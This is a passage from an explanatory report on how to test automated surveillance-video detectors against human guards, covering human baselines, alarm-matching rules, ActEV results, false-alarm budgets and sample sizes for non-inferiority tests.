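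Miss rates from luggage screening cannot be used to correct for this. "One in a hundred" has a clear meaning for a screener, who has to decide about every bag, but a guard watching a fence makes no such series of decisions, so one crossing in 50 hours cannot be converted into a percentage of trials.

### Unexpected events

People can also look straight at something and fail to notice it because their attention is on something else, which is called inattentional blindness. Näsholm and two colleagues tested this with a staged scene in an alleyway. They asked two groups to describe anything suspicious as it happened: 84 infantry soldiers who monitored CCTV as part of their duties, and 87 civilians who had never monitored it. While actors argued, appeared to deal drugs and stole a bicycle, a woman appeared in the background for nine seconds. In one version she put down a suspicious parcel, and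 in the other she was dressed as a pirate with a parrot on her shoulder.

Afterwards, 66% of participants failed to report her correctly. They missed the pirate more often (79%) than the woman with the parcel (55%), presumably because they were looking for security threats. The soldiers did no better than the civilians, and the length of the video (two or 43 minutes) made no significant difference. In a pilot test, all 20 people who had been looking out for the woman saw her, so she was visible enough to notice.

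The result depends on what counts as noticing. Some participants saw someone but described the person wrongly, in one case as a man with a saxophone. When the researchers accepted any mention of a figure in the background, the share who missed the woman with the parcel fell from 55% to 24%. A real operator who noticed a vague figure could zoom in, so the lower number may be more relevant to a control room.

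Either number weakens a common argument for keeping a person on watch, which is that people notice things nobody thought to define. People do notice such things, as the operators in Huntingdon did when they spotted three boys out at night, but a guard following a fight may not see someone behind it leave a bag. A test of people should include a few overlapping events, and the owner should not assume that guards would have noticed every unforeseen event that a machine misses.

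### Artificial targets

Airports insert false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that baggage screeners see, partly to keep the screeners alert. Donald tried the same idea with the diamond-plant video. One group watched the plain video. A second watched it with simple shapes added, such as a fish or a leaf, and a third watched it with added photographs of people performing the behaviours the viewers were supposed to find. The second and third groups each saw 12 added images, for four seconds each, and had to call them out.

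The additions made no significant difference to how many of the 18 behaviours people detected in the video. On average, the group with the plain video detected 9.25, the group with shapes 8.50, and the group with photographs 9.26. The *Security Journal* version of the trial, *CCTV*, mentions signs of better alertness but confirms that the effect was not statistically significant. Among the generalists, the photographs roughly doubled the false alarms, but there were only 13 generalists across the three groups, so this could easily be due to chance.

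In the same trial, operators noticed 86% of the inserted shapes and 89% of the inserted photographs, but only 55% of the real or acted behaviours. A manager who judged a control room by its score on inserted pictures would therefore badly overrate it. Artificial events can measure operators' performance only if they are as hard to notice as the events operators need to detect at that site. In practice, this means having someone act out an intrusion, for example by climbing the fence.

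### No ready-made comparison with machines

A site could avoid some of this work if a recent study had given people and a machine the same long video, but a limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no such study. The closest was *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), in which people and algorithms judged whether five-second clips were real or computer-generated. People did much better, with a mean score of 93 on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfection 100. One of the algorithms scored 69. But judging a clip you are given is very different from noticing an event on a quiet night. The researchers also averaged several people's ratings of each clip, which is usually more accurate than using one person's rating.

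Evidence on drone-video analysts is just as limited. The closest study found was *Patterns of Analyst Attention* (Matzen, Stites and colleagues, 2018), a pilot project at Sandia. It developed ways to record eye movements and brain activity while people watched material designed to resemble continuous sensor data, including animated surveillance scenes made with video-game characters. The participants were Sandia employees, and the purpose was to try out the method. The results cannot be used to estimate what share of events a working air force crew detects, and that share would have to be measured before any comparison with a machine.

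### Building a fair human baseline

The human baseline has to come from the people the machine would replace, doing the job as they normally do it. For the north fence, that means everyone on the rota, including the guard who gives too many false alarms. They should watch the fence and all their other cameras on the usual monitors, with the radio on and their normal breaks. They should also answer the phone and open the gate for deliveries if they usually do. A test without these distractions wouldn't measure how well the guards watch the fence on a normal shift.

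Testing over whole shifts matters because fatigue and the hour of the night can affect how well guards detect events. The owner could record the fence camera during ordinary shifts, keep the guards' reports with their times, and later run the machine on the same recording. Six weeks would give about 1,000 hours of video and 20 crossings. This works for a fixed camera. If guards can turn or zoom the camera, their choices determine what the recording shows and may account for part of the machine's success. The owner would then need a separate fixed view of the same area.

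Some fences are climbed too rarely for this. If it happens once a year, the owner will have to stage crossings, and staging one a week makes them about 50 times as common as usual. Guards are then likely to do better than they would in an ordinary year, especially if they know when to expect a test. Spreading the staged crossings unpredictably over many weeks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The owner can report the test's base rate with the result, so that readers don't mistake the result for performance at the real rate.

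The guards need the same written definition of an event as the machine, but Hodgetts and colleagues note that some employers tell operators only to "do surveillance" or "look out for incidents". The guards also need a fair time limit for responding. The University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events* reports that council operators in Manchester seemed to wait about two seconds before judging a scene, possibly to avoid false alarms. If the limit is very short, a tester could count this wait as a failure.

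The ground truth must not depend on what the guards noticed. If the warehouse used its incident log as the ground truth, the guards would automatically score 100%, because the log contains only the events they reported. The machine could match that score but never beat it. The annotators who mark the recording should therefore see neither the guards' reports nor the machine's alarms.

A guard's false report is most comparable to a machine alarm that is still wrong after a person has verified it. A guard who sees a shadow move will usually take a second look and say nothing, whereas a machine raises an alarm and leaves the second look to a person. The owner should also count all alarms raised before verification, since someone has to check them.

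### Three baselines for one fence

The result of even a careful test depends on whom it measures. Suppose the warehouse tests its people in three ways on 20 crossings, with the following invented results. The machine detects 18 of the 20.

| Who watches, and how | Crossings detected |
|---|---|
| The best guard, shown one-minute clips of the fence alone | 19 |
| An average guard, on a normal shift with nine cameras | 12 |
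| The full team of two guards, on a normal shift | 15 |

The machine performs worse than the expert but better than the other two, so a supplier could truthfully claim that it outperforms people, and the guards' union could truthfully deny it.

The expert's score measures how many crossings a person can recognise when the picture is good and there is nothing else to do. It helps check that the camera shows enough detail, but no site staffs its fence that way. The average guard's score applies to a site where a guard watches alone. Where a team watches, the owner needs the team's score, because that is the level of detection the site loses when the team stops watching.

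A team's detection rate depends on how its members share the work as well as on their individual rates. If two people each detect 55% of events, watch the same picture and miss events independently, together they will detect 1 − 0.45², or about 80%. The true figure is probably lower, because events that are hard for one person to see tend to be hard for the other. Not everyone on a team watches the video. In the drone crews that RAND described, one analyst watched it while others talked to the pilot or supervised.

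Town-centre operators usually divide the cameras between them instead. Their recall is then

team recall = share of events on a camera that someone is viewing × share of those that the viewer detects.

If operators choose cameras well enough that 60% of events occur on one they are viewing, and they detect 55% of those, the team detects 33% of all events by watching. A machine that monitors every camera could detect a larger share even if it were worse than every operator at watching a single screen.

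The team's baseline score should also include only the crossings that the guards noticed for themselves. If a passer-by phones about a man on the fence and a guard then finds him on camera, the guard shouldn't get credit for detecting him, because people will still phone after the guards stop watching.

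## Scoring detection over continuous video

A test on continuous video produces a ground truth, with the start and end of each event, and a log of the machine's alarms. The tester has to decide which alarm belongs to which event before calculating recall or a false-alarm rate. If two testers use different matching rules, one can report a hit and the other a miss for the same break-in, even with the same video and the same alarms.

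### Matching alarms to events

The i-LIDS testers counted an alarm if it came within ten seconds of the start of the event. Research evaluations often use overlap instead. In ActEV (Activities in Extended Video), a series of evaluations by NIST, a detection has to name the right activity and overlap with it for at least one second, or for half the activity's length if it lasts less than a second (Lee, Fiscus and colleagues, 2021, *ActEV 2021 Sequestered Data Leaderboard (SDL) Evaluation Plan*).

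A stricter measure is temporal intersection over union (tIoU), which divides the time the alarm and the event overlap by the total time covered by either. An alarm that starts and ends exactly with the event scores 1. Testers choose the minimum score an alarm needs to count as a detection, often between 0.2 and 0.5.

Suppose a man takes 20 seconds to climb the north fence, from 02:14:00 to 02:14:20. The table shows how four possible outputs from the machine would score. Both middle columns use the one-second overlap, but one measures false alarms by duration and the other by number.

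| Machine's output | Ten-second window | Overlap, false alarms by duration | Overlap, false alarms by number | tIoU of at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm, 02:14:08 to 02:14:28 | Hit | Hit, 8 seconds false | Hit | Hit |
| One alarm, 02:14:12 to 02:14:32 | Miss, 1 false alarm | Hit, 12 seconds false | Hit | Hit |
| Three 3-second alarms, starting at 02:14:01, 02:14:05 and 02:14:09 | Hit | Hit | Hit, 2 false alarms | Miss, 3 false alarms |
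| One alarm, 02:00:00 to 03:00:00 | Miss, 1 false alarm | Hit, 3,580 seconds false | Hit | Miss, 1 false alarm |

The three short alarms would probably satisfy a guard, yet they fail the tIoU test because each covers only 15% of the climb. The hour-long alarm is useless, but it gets a perfect score if the tester accepts any overlap as a detection and counts false alarms by number rather than duration.

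ActEV also requires one-to-one matching between detections and activities. Without this rule, a single detection as long as the whole video would match every activity in it. If two people abandon packages at the same moment and the system reports one, the other counts as missed. When several pairings are possible, the scoring software picks the one with the fewest misses.

None of the overlap rules directly penalizes late detection. The 2021 ActEV systems could process all the video before returning any detections, as an investigator might with recordings. Their scores therefore don't measure how quickly the systems detect events, which unattended monitoring depends on.

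Overlap rules also work poorly for scoring people. When a guard says "man on the fence", the report has a time but no duration, so a tester cannot calculate its overlap with the event. To compare guards with a machine, the warehouse owner needs a window that works for both, such as from the start of the climb until the last moment when a response would still help. Further reports of the same climb can count as repeats. The window shouldn't be too long, though, because false alarms can fall inside it by chance. With a one-minute window, a machine that gives six false alarms an hour at random would get credit for about 10% of events this way.

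### The error trade-off curve

Most detectors give each possible event a confidence score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A tester can get many pairs of results from one test by varying the threshold, as in this invented example for the north fence, with 20 crossings in 1,000 hours.

| Threshold | Crossings detected | Miss rate | False alarms | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
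| Very high | 14 | 30% | 5 | 0.005 |
| High | 16 | 20% | 12 | 0.012 |
| In use | 18 | 10% | 42 | 0.042 |
| Low | 19 | 5% | 200 | 0.200 |

The detection error trade-off (DET) curve plots these pairs, with false alarms along the bottom and misses up the side. A better detector has a curve closer to the bottom left corner. The curve shows how many more false alarms come with each reduction in misses. Here, catching the nineteenth crossing means accepting 158 more false alarms.

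The curves of two detectors can cross, so one may be better at five false alarms per 1,000 hours but worse at 200. The owner needs to compare them at a false-alarm rate the site can accept, and to fix the threshold before the final test. Choosing the best-looking threshold afterwards tunes the detector to the test video, and it is likely to perform worse on new video.

### What ActEV measured

NIST began ActEV in 2018 to support a programme at IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The early rounds used VIRAT, a collection of outdoor surveillance video. Later rounds used the MEVA dataset. Corona, Osterdahl and colleagues (2020) describe in *MEVA* how they filmed about 100 actors over three weeks at a training site in Indiana with real streets and buildings. The weather ranged from snow to extreme heat, and the scenarios included a footrace. The organisers gave instructions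 to small squads because actors with individual scripts concentrated on hitting their marks and looked less natural.

One team of annotators marked the activities, and experts then audited the work. Corona and colleagues also reviewed high-confidence false alarms from systems in the evaluation and found that the annotators had missed fewer than 0.6% of activities. This check could not reveal activities that the systems had also missed.

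ActEV scores each type of activity separately and then averages the results. Its probability of missed detection is simply the miss rate. For false alarms, the original measure was a share of time:

time-based false alarm = Σ max(0, Sᵢ − Rᵢ) / N

For each frame i, S is the number of detections in progress and R is the number of real activities in progress. The surplus is the amount by which S exceeds R, if it does. The surpluses are summed over all frames and divided by N, the number of frames in which no activity of that type is happening. If a system wrongly reports "person opens trunk" for six minutes of an hour-long video in which no trunk is opened, the result is 0.1. Two false detections at the same moment count twice as much as one.

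NIST's *ActEV Sequestered Data Leaderboard* ranked systems by the area under the DET curve between 0% and 20% false-alarm time, divided by 0.2 so that the result falls between 0 and 1:

normalised area = (1 / 0.2) × ∫ P_miss(x) dx, for x from 0 to 0.2

Here x is the false-alarm time and P_miss(x) is the miss rate at that level. The normalised area is therefore the average miss rate over the range, and lower is better. Suppose a system detects nothing below 1% false-alarm time, misses half of the activities between 1% and 5%, and misses 40% between 5% and 20%. Its normalised area is (0.01 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.4) / 0.2, or 0.45.

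Two-thirds of the normalised area score comes from the part of the curve above 5% false-alarm time, where few control rooms could work. At 20%, false detections of one activity fill 12 minutes of every hour. For all 37 activities in the larger MEVA tests, they would add up to 7.4 hours of clips per hour of video. IARPA's ranking used the miss rate at 2%, which is more realistic but would still mean about 44 minutes of clips per hour of video if somebody checked each one separately. The normalised area is a reasonable way to rank research systems, but it doesn't show how any of them would perform at a threshold a site could use.

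### Results by year

ActEV had two branches. For the leaderboard, developers sent their software to NIST, which ran it on hidden video. For NIST's annual TRECVID workshop, teams downloaded the test video and ran their own systems. *TRECVID 2020* (2021) describes both branches, with the leaderboard using 37 activities on MEVA and the workshop using 35 on VIRAT.

The workshop results come from *TRECVID 2019* (2020); Fiscus, Lee and colleagues' *TRECVID22 Activity Detection in Extended Video Task Summary* (2022); the 2023 slides of BUPT-MCPRL, a team at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications; and Awad, Fiscus and colleagues' *TRECVID 2024* (2025). The miss rates for 2022 to 2024 are measured at 0.1 false alarms per minute for each activity, or six an hour. "With location" means the system also had to mark where in the picture the activity took place.

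| Round | Test video | Activities | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 workshop | VIRAT | 18 | Area 0.484 |
| 2019 leaderboard | MEVA | 37 | Area 0.416 |
| 2020 leaderboard, as of 19 March | MEVA, 140 hours | 37 | Area 0.444 on ordinary cameras, 0.685 on infrared |
| 2022 workshop | MEVA, 16 hours | 20 | 58.1% missed; 63.1% with location |
| 2023 workshop | MEVA, the same 16 hours | 20 | 57.8% missed, probably with location |
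| 2024 workshop | MEVA, the same 16 hours | 20 | 76.9% missed; 82.3% with location |

The table has no entries for the workshop rounds of 2018, 2020 and 2021. Its rows do not form a trend, because NIST changed the video, the activities and the measure over the years. Even the drop in performance between 2023 and 2024 is misleading, because BUPT-MCPRL, which had been far ahead of everyone else, was not among the three teams in 2024. The 2024 winner, from Hangzhou Dianzi University, had cut its miss rate from 97.3% to 76.9% since 2022.

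The best entry on the 2019 leaderboard ran about 15% slower than real time. NIST also calculated a score that treats such a system as if it had stopped once it ran out of time, which worsened the entry's result from 0.416 to 0.655. The best system that kept up with the video scored 0.438, making it the best choice for live monitoring.

In 2021, the NIST workshop also switched from measuring false-alarm time to counting false alarms per minute. Awad and colleagues explain that developers who optimised for false-alarm time had produced systems that split detections into many fragments. When evaluators reviewed the output of the top systems, the number of detections overwhelmed them. Similarly, a person has to look at each of the three short alarms on the north fence, even though they add no false-alarm time. The new measure led to systems with fewer and better detections.

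A miss rate of 58% at six false alarms an hour is poor, but it does not measure how often a modern intruder detector misses intruders, because most ActEV activities are ordinary actions such as sitting down, reading a document or texting. Corona and colleagues class only two of the 37 activities as threats, abandoning a package and stealing an object, and NIST included neither in the 20 activities it used from 2022. Systems detected vehicle activities better than those involving people. NIST's published results did not include scores for people watching the same video.

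The latest results found are from 2024 and predate the current generation of AI models. Developers can no longer submit newer systems, because NIST's *ActEV* website is offline and the remaining static copy accepts no registrations. NIST published its scoring software, so the owner of a monitored site could still apply the same measures to local video.

### Why frame-level AUC does not describe an alarm system

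Video anomaly detectors look for anything abnormal instead of a list of defined events. Researchers who build them usually report a frame-level AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of abnormal frames flagged against the share of normal frames flagged as the score threshold changes. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal frame gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

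The AUC is a sensible measure of how well the scores separate frames that contain an event from frames that don't. But an operator receives alarms, and the AUC is calculated without choosing a threshold or grouping frames into alarms. An hour of video at 25 frames a second has 90,000 frames. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of them, those 900 frames could form one false alarm lasting 36 seconds or 900 separate false alarms of one frame each, and the AUC could be the same.

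Long events also count for more than short ones. Suppose a test contains one ten-minute fight and nine ten-second thefts. A detector that flags the whole fight and none of the thefts finds 87% of the abnormal frames but only one of the ten events.

In *From Frames to Events* (April 2026), Rashvand, Yao and colleagues measured how much this matters. They took three published detectors that analyse the movement of human skeletons in video and ran them on four public datasets. They flagged frames using a fixed threshold, joined consecutive flagged frames into events, and compared these with the real events by tIoU. The table gives the range across the three detectors at a tIoU of 0.2, the most lenient setting.

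| Dataset | Real events | Frame-level AUC | Event precision | Event recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHT | 121 | 0.81–0.87 | 58–65% | 91–92% |
| CHAD | 190 | 0.55–0.57 | 18–26% | 64–72% |
| NWPUC | 137 | 0.62–0.64 | about 10% | 54–62% |
| HuVAD | 1,691 | 0.52–0.65 | 35–40% | 64–74% |

The widest gap was on NWPUC, where about nine in ten reported events were wrong. When Rashvand and colleagues required a tIoU of 0.5, precision on NWPUC fell to about 4% and recall to 21–23%. This poor performance is hard to predict from the AUC. One detector had almost the same AUC on NWPUC (0.635) and HuVAD (0.649), but its event precision was four times as high on HuVAD.

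The NWPUC figures also allow a rough estimate of the workload. One detector found 78 of the 137 events with a precision of 9.55%, which implies about 740 false reports. If the video ran at 25 frames a second, the test lasted a little over four hours, so the detector produced more than 170 false reports an hour.

Some of those reports were probably fragments of real events, which an operator would not consider false. The tIoU rule penalises a detector for getting an event's start and end wrong as well as for missing it, so the study makes these detectors look somewhat worse than they would be in a control room. Two other features of the study favour the detectors. The researchers chose each threshold from the detector's scores on the test data, and abnormal frames made up between 17% and 47% of each dataset, far more than on a real camera, which raises precision.

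Smoothing the scores over time helped a little. A new detector that judges longer stretches of video reached 40% precision on CHAD, compared with 26% for the best older detector, but it made no real difference on NWPUC. Event scoring is a clear improvement on frame-level AUC, but a buyer who wants to run detection unattended would still need to know the delay before each alarm and the number of false alarms per hour.

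### Recall at a fixed false-alarm budget

A more direct approach is to decide how many false alarms people can tolerate, then measure how many events the machine catches without exceeding that number. *PROVIA* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) used this approach for a different task. Its detector uses video from a camera worn by someone cooking or assembling something to warn of mistakes as they happen.

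They set budgets of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 false alarm per minute. For each budget, they chose the threshold on a separate set of recordings and kept it fixed for the test. They also tested three controls that raised alarms without using the video, based on the time elapsed, the number of steps completed, or how often people had made mistakes at that step in the training data. The table compares the detector with the best control at each budget.

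| Share of mistakes caught | 0.1 per minute | 0.5 per minute | 1 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaptainCook4D (cooking), detector | 15% | 60% | 84% |
| CaptainCook4D, best control | 10% | 53% | 83% |
| HoloAssist (mixed tasks), detector | 3% | 12% | 21% |
| HoloAssist, best control | 2% | 6% | 14% |

On the cooking videos, the detector's recall was 84%, only slightly above the 83% reached by a method with no access to the images. At the tightest budget, the detector had a larger relative lead but caught few mistakes. On a third dataset, IndustReal, no method beat all the controls at any budget, although that test contained only 17 mistakes.

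Wen and colleagues also criticise an earlier test that cut each recording at the first mistake. A rule that reported two events at fixed times, without using any of the video, got a perfect score on that test.

Surveillance tests can have the same flaw. If a supplier stages every fence crossing five minutes into a clip, a timer that raises an alarm at five minutes could pass. The warehouse owner can guard against this by scoring a simple timer alongside the machine and by staging crossings at unpredictable times.

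A frozen threshold does not guarantee the budgeted false-alarm rate either. With thresholds chosen for 0.1 false alarms per minute, the new detector produced 0.075 per minute on the cooking test and 0.126 on IndustReal. The tester therefore has to report the rate the detector actually reached, as Wen and colleagues did. At the middle budget, they found that the median alarm came 9.3 seconds after the mistake ended in the cooking videos and half a second after it ended on HoloAssist.

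Their budgets would be far too loose for a control room. Even the tightest, 0.1 false alarms per minute, allows six an hour from one camera, or 600 from a hundred. But the method transfers well, because a site can choose a false-alarm rate its staff can handle and require suppliers to report recall at that rate.

### When events are rare

Even a tight budget can leave operators with almost nothing but false alarms. Suppose a camera sees one event per 1,000 hours, and a machine has a recall of 0.95 and gives 0.1 false alarms per camera-hour. Over 1,000 camera-hours, it raises 0.95 true alarms on average and 100 false ones:

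precision = 0.95 / (0.95 + 100) = 0.0094, or about 0.9%

With a hundred cameras, operators would get ten false alarms an hour and one true alarm about every ten and a half hours, or roughly 105 false alarms for each true one. The machine would also miss an event about every 200 hours without anyone knowing.

Better recall hardly changes the precision. A machine that caught every event would still have a precision of only 1%. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.00095 per camera-hour, about a hundredth of what it was.

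A machine with a precision of 0.9% can still be useful, because ten short checks an hour may be much less work than watching a hundred cameras. To judge this, the buyer needs the number of alarms per hour, which cannot be worked out from precision alone. The same precision could mean one alarm a week or one a minute, depending on how often events occur and how many cameras there are.

### The figures a milestone must state

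A reliability milestone for unattended monitoring needs at least four figures, all from the same version of the machine, at the same threshold and on the same video. The following example figures for the north fence are again invented.

| Figure | North fence |
|---|---|
| Recall by event type | 18 of 20 people who climbed over; 3 of 6 who cut through |
| False alarms per camera-hour | 0.042 |
| Distribution of time to detection for climbs | 10 within 8 seconds, 16 within 15 seconds, 18 within 40 seconds, 2 never |
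| Share of time the system was working | 985 of 1,000 hours, or 98.5% |

Recall for the two event types combined is 21 out of 26, or 81%. This figure does not show that the machine misses half of the people with bolt cutters, and it would rise if the test included more climbers, even if the machine stayed the same. False alarms need to be counted in the same run as recall, since a supplier could otherwise quote recall at a low threshold and false alarms at a high one.

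An average time to detection would be misleading because it leaves out the events the machine never detected, which the full distribution includes. If an intruder needs 15 seconds to reach the warehouse door, the useful result is that the machine detected 16 out of 20 climbs, or 80%, within that time. The two later alarms are of little help.

The share of time the system is working matters because a frozen camera or a crashed server produces no alarms, just like a quiet night. If the machine detects 90% of climbs while it is running and runs 98.5% of the time, its overall recall for climbs is about 89%, provided outages are unrelated to break-ins. They may be related, since a storm can cut the power and an intruder can cut a cable. The milestone should therefore say whether an event during an outage counts as a miss, and it should count as one if nobody is watching the video.

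## How much testing shows that a machine is as good as people

A test gives only an estimate of recall. If the machine on the north fence detects 18 of 20 crossings, its long-run recall could plausibly be anything from about 68% to 99%. Narrowing that range often takes hundreds of events, which many sites would need years to record.

### Three different claims

A supplier who says a machine is "good enough" could mean any of three things. The machine may meet a fixed standard, such as a recall of at least 95%, regardless of how well the guards do. It may be non-inferior, meaning that its recall is no more than an agreed margin below theirs. Or it may be superior, detecting more events than they do. A machine that detects 60% of events is superior to guards who detect 50%, but it fails the 95% standard. If the machine detects 96% and the guards detect 98%, it meets the standard but is not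 superior.

Each claim needs a test that starts by assuming the claim is false. SAS's *Introduction to Power and Sample Size Analysis*, a statistics manual, sets out the two hypotheses of a non-inferiority test. With M for the machine's recall, P for the people's and δ for the margin, they are:

starting assumption: M ≤ P − δ

claim to prove: M > P − δ

The owner accepts the claim only if the results would have a small chance, usually 5% or less, of occurring if the starting assumption were true.

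An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that there is no difference, so failing to find one proves none of the three claims. Suppose the guards detect 18 of 20 crossings and the machine detects 14. The guards detected five crossings that the machine missed, and the machine detected one that the guards missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time, so the supplier can truthfully report "no significant difference". But the same data are compatible with a machine whose detection rate is about 40 percentage points lower than the guards'. A smaller test would be even less likely to find a difference, so accepting this result as proof would favour suppliers who test less.

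Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, warned doctors about this mistake, but it persisted. *Methodological standards in non-inferiority AIDS trials*, a review of AIDS drug trials, found that most concluded a new treatment was similar to the old one, but only half of those trials had demonstrated non-inferiority.

A non-inferior machine may still be poor. As *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials* points out, two drugs can be equally effective or equally ineffective. If a control-room team detects 33% of events, a machine that detects 30% is within five points of it. Any machine would also look non-inferior if the test events were impossible to see or impossible to miss. An owner who needs a minimum level of detection therefore has to test for that too.

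The margin also needs to be justified, but *Quality of reporting of clinical non-inferiority and equivalence randomised trials* found a justification in only a quarter of the medical reports it covered. One way to justify a margin is to convert it into missed events, which the owner can judge more easily than percentage points. On the north fence, with 20 crossings per 1,000 hours, a five-point margin means one more missed crossing every six weeks, or about nine a year.

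Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme, had no formal performance requirements for its models, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). The team tested models on data that suppliers had never seen, and accepted a model when the team and the users agreed that it performed adequately. This testing led the team to hold back an update that was worse than the version it was meant to replace, but such an agreement does not limit how many events a model may miss.

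### Testing without a miss

The simplest way to prove that a machine meets a fixed standard is to test it on enough events that a worse machine would almost certainly miss one. If a machine's true recall is R and it detects each event independently, its chance of detecting two in a row is R × R, and its chance of detecting n in a row is Rⁿ.

A machine with a recall of 95% has a 60% chance of detecting ten events in a row, so a perfect score on ten events proves little. The tester needs a number of events for which that chance is no more than 5%:

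0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

Detecting 59 events without a miss therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that recall is at least 95%. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula for software that estimates the ages of shop customers. The next table also shows how long it would take to collect the events on one camera if nobody staged any.

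| Recall to prove | Events without a miss | North fence, 20 events per 1,000 hours | Quiet camera, 1 event per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 2 months | 3.3 years |
| 95% | 59 | 4 months | 6.7 years |
| 99% | 299 | 1.7 years | 34 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 17 years | 342 years |

A site with many cameras collects camera-years faster, but someone still has to find the events in the video. Thirty-four camera-years is 299,000 hours of video, which would take one annotator working 1,700 hours a year about 176 years to watch at normal speed.

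Requiring a perfect score can also fail a good machine. A machine with a true recall of 99% has only a 55% chance of detecting all 59 events. Allowing a few misses makes the test fairer but requires more events. Passing any of the four versions of the test in this table shows a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence.

| Misses allowed | Events needed | Chance that a machine with 99% recall passes |
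|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

*CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with software controllers, gives the equivalent numbers for 90% confidence as 45, 77, 105 and 132. The tester has to choose which version of the test to use before starting. If the tester extends the test to 93 events whenever a machine misses one of the first 59, a machine with a recall of exactly 95% has two chances to pass and will pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

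The alarm threshold must also stay fixed. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set theirs after the test, at a level just sufficient to catch every under-age customer, and acknowledged that this can make the software look more reliable than it is.

### The rule of three

False alarms and breakdowns can happen at any moment, so the tester counts them per hour. If an event happens at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it doesn't happen in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. So if the event doesn't happen in T hours, the tester can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/T per hour.

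A machine that gives no false alarms in 100 hours could therefore have a true rate of up to 0.03 an hour. That is less than one a day from one camera, but three an hour from a hundred cameras. Any false alarms during the test raise this limit. The north fence had 42 false alarms in 1,000 hours, so its true rate could be as high as about 1.3 a day, and the test doesn't show that the rate is at most one a day.

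Similarly, if the machine misses none of n events, its miss rate is below about 3/n, or 1% for 299 events. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing the side effects of treatments, recommends asking of any count of zero how thoroughly people looked, how many cases they observed, and for how long.

Both questions apply when a supplier reports 1,000 hours without a known miss. If nobody reviewed the video, the count of known misses would be zero however many events the machine missed. Even with a thorough review, 1,000 hours is too short a test for a camera that averages one event per 1,000 hours. There is a 37% chance that no event happened in that time, and then a machine that was switched off would also have no misses.

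### People and machine on the same video

The tester should compare a machine with guards on the same video, which is called a paired design. Suppose this test gives the following invented results for 495 events on the north fence.

| | Guards detected | Guards missed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine detected | 347 | 50 |
| Machine missed | 49 | 49 |

The machine detected 397 events and the guards 396. The 347 events that both detected and the 49 that both missed affect the two scores equally, so only the 99 events on which they disagreed can show which is better. The machine alone detected 50 of those and the guards alone detected 49, which puts the machine ahead by 0.2 percentage points.

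The standard error, which is how much this difference would typically vary between such tests, is about √99 / 495, or 2.0 points. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of error, the tester subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the difference. This gives −3.1 points, which is above −5, so the machine is non-inferior with a five-point margin. It would still pass if the guards won the disagreements 53 to 46, but not if they won 54 to 45. To be judged superior, it would have to win by at least 58 to 41.

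The tester can work out the number of events in advance. Write D for the share of events on which the two disagree. If there is no true difference between them, the standard error is √(D/n). For an 80% chance that an equally good machine passes, called 80% power, the margin has to be 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors wide. So

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × D / δ²

If D is 20% and δ is five percentage points, n is 6.18 × 0.20 / 0.0025, or about 495 events. The next table gives n for other values of D and δ.

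| Disagreement | 10-point margin | 5-point margin | 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62 | 248 | 1,546 |
| 20% | 124 | 495 | 3,092 |
| 30% | 186 | 742 | 4,637 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of events needed, so small margins soon become impractical. The machine's true quality matters just as much. With the same power, 20% disagreement and a five-point margin, a machine that is truly five points better than the guards needs only about 122 events. One that is truly two points worse needs about 1,370, even though it is within the margin and should pass.

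The disagreement rate is hard to know before the test, but *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives a formula for its upper and lower limits. If people and the machine each detect 80% of events, the rate is between zero and 32%, unless one tends to catch what the other misses. A small pilot test can narrow this range.

Pairing saves the most events when the guards and the machine tend to miss the same ones. If the guards and the machine each had a recall of 80% and were tested on different events, a five-point margin would take about 790 events for each, or 1,580 in all. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing for comparisons of language models and calls the gain in precision "free".

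### Events that are not independent

All of these numbers are valid only if the events are independent. Twenty crossings by one actor on one foggy night are not independent, because if the machine misses the actor once, it will probably miss the actor again for the same reason. Counting them as 20 separate results overstates the evidence.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If events come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, then

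effective number of events = actual number / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 from each person. Segments from the same person have a correlation of 0.60, so the 600 segments carry as much information as about 48 independent ones.

Suppose the warehouse hires 20 actors to climb the fence 25 times each, and the correlation between results for the same actor is only 0.1. The 500 crossings then give about as much information as 147 independent ones. More climbs by the same actors would add little, because 20 actors can never give more information than 20 / 0.1 = 200 independent crossings. With five climbs each, the owner would need 139 actors to match 495 independent crossings. Adding people, nights and places on the fence is therefore better than repeating the same climb.

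Nobody knows ρ exactly, and it differs for each measure. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows were as informative as about 217 independent rows for estimating the median, but 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. The number of actors or nights is therefore a safer guide to the size of a test than the number of events.

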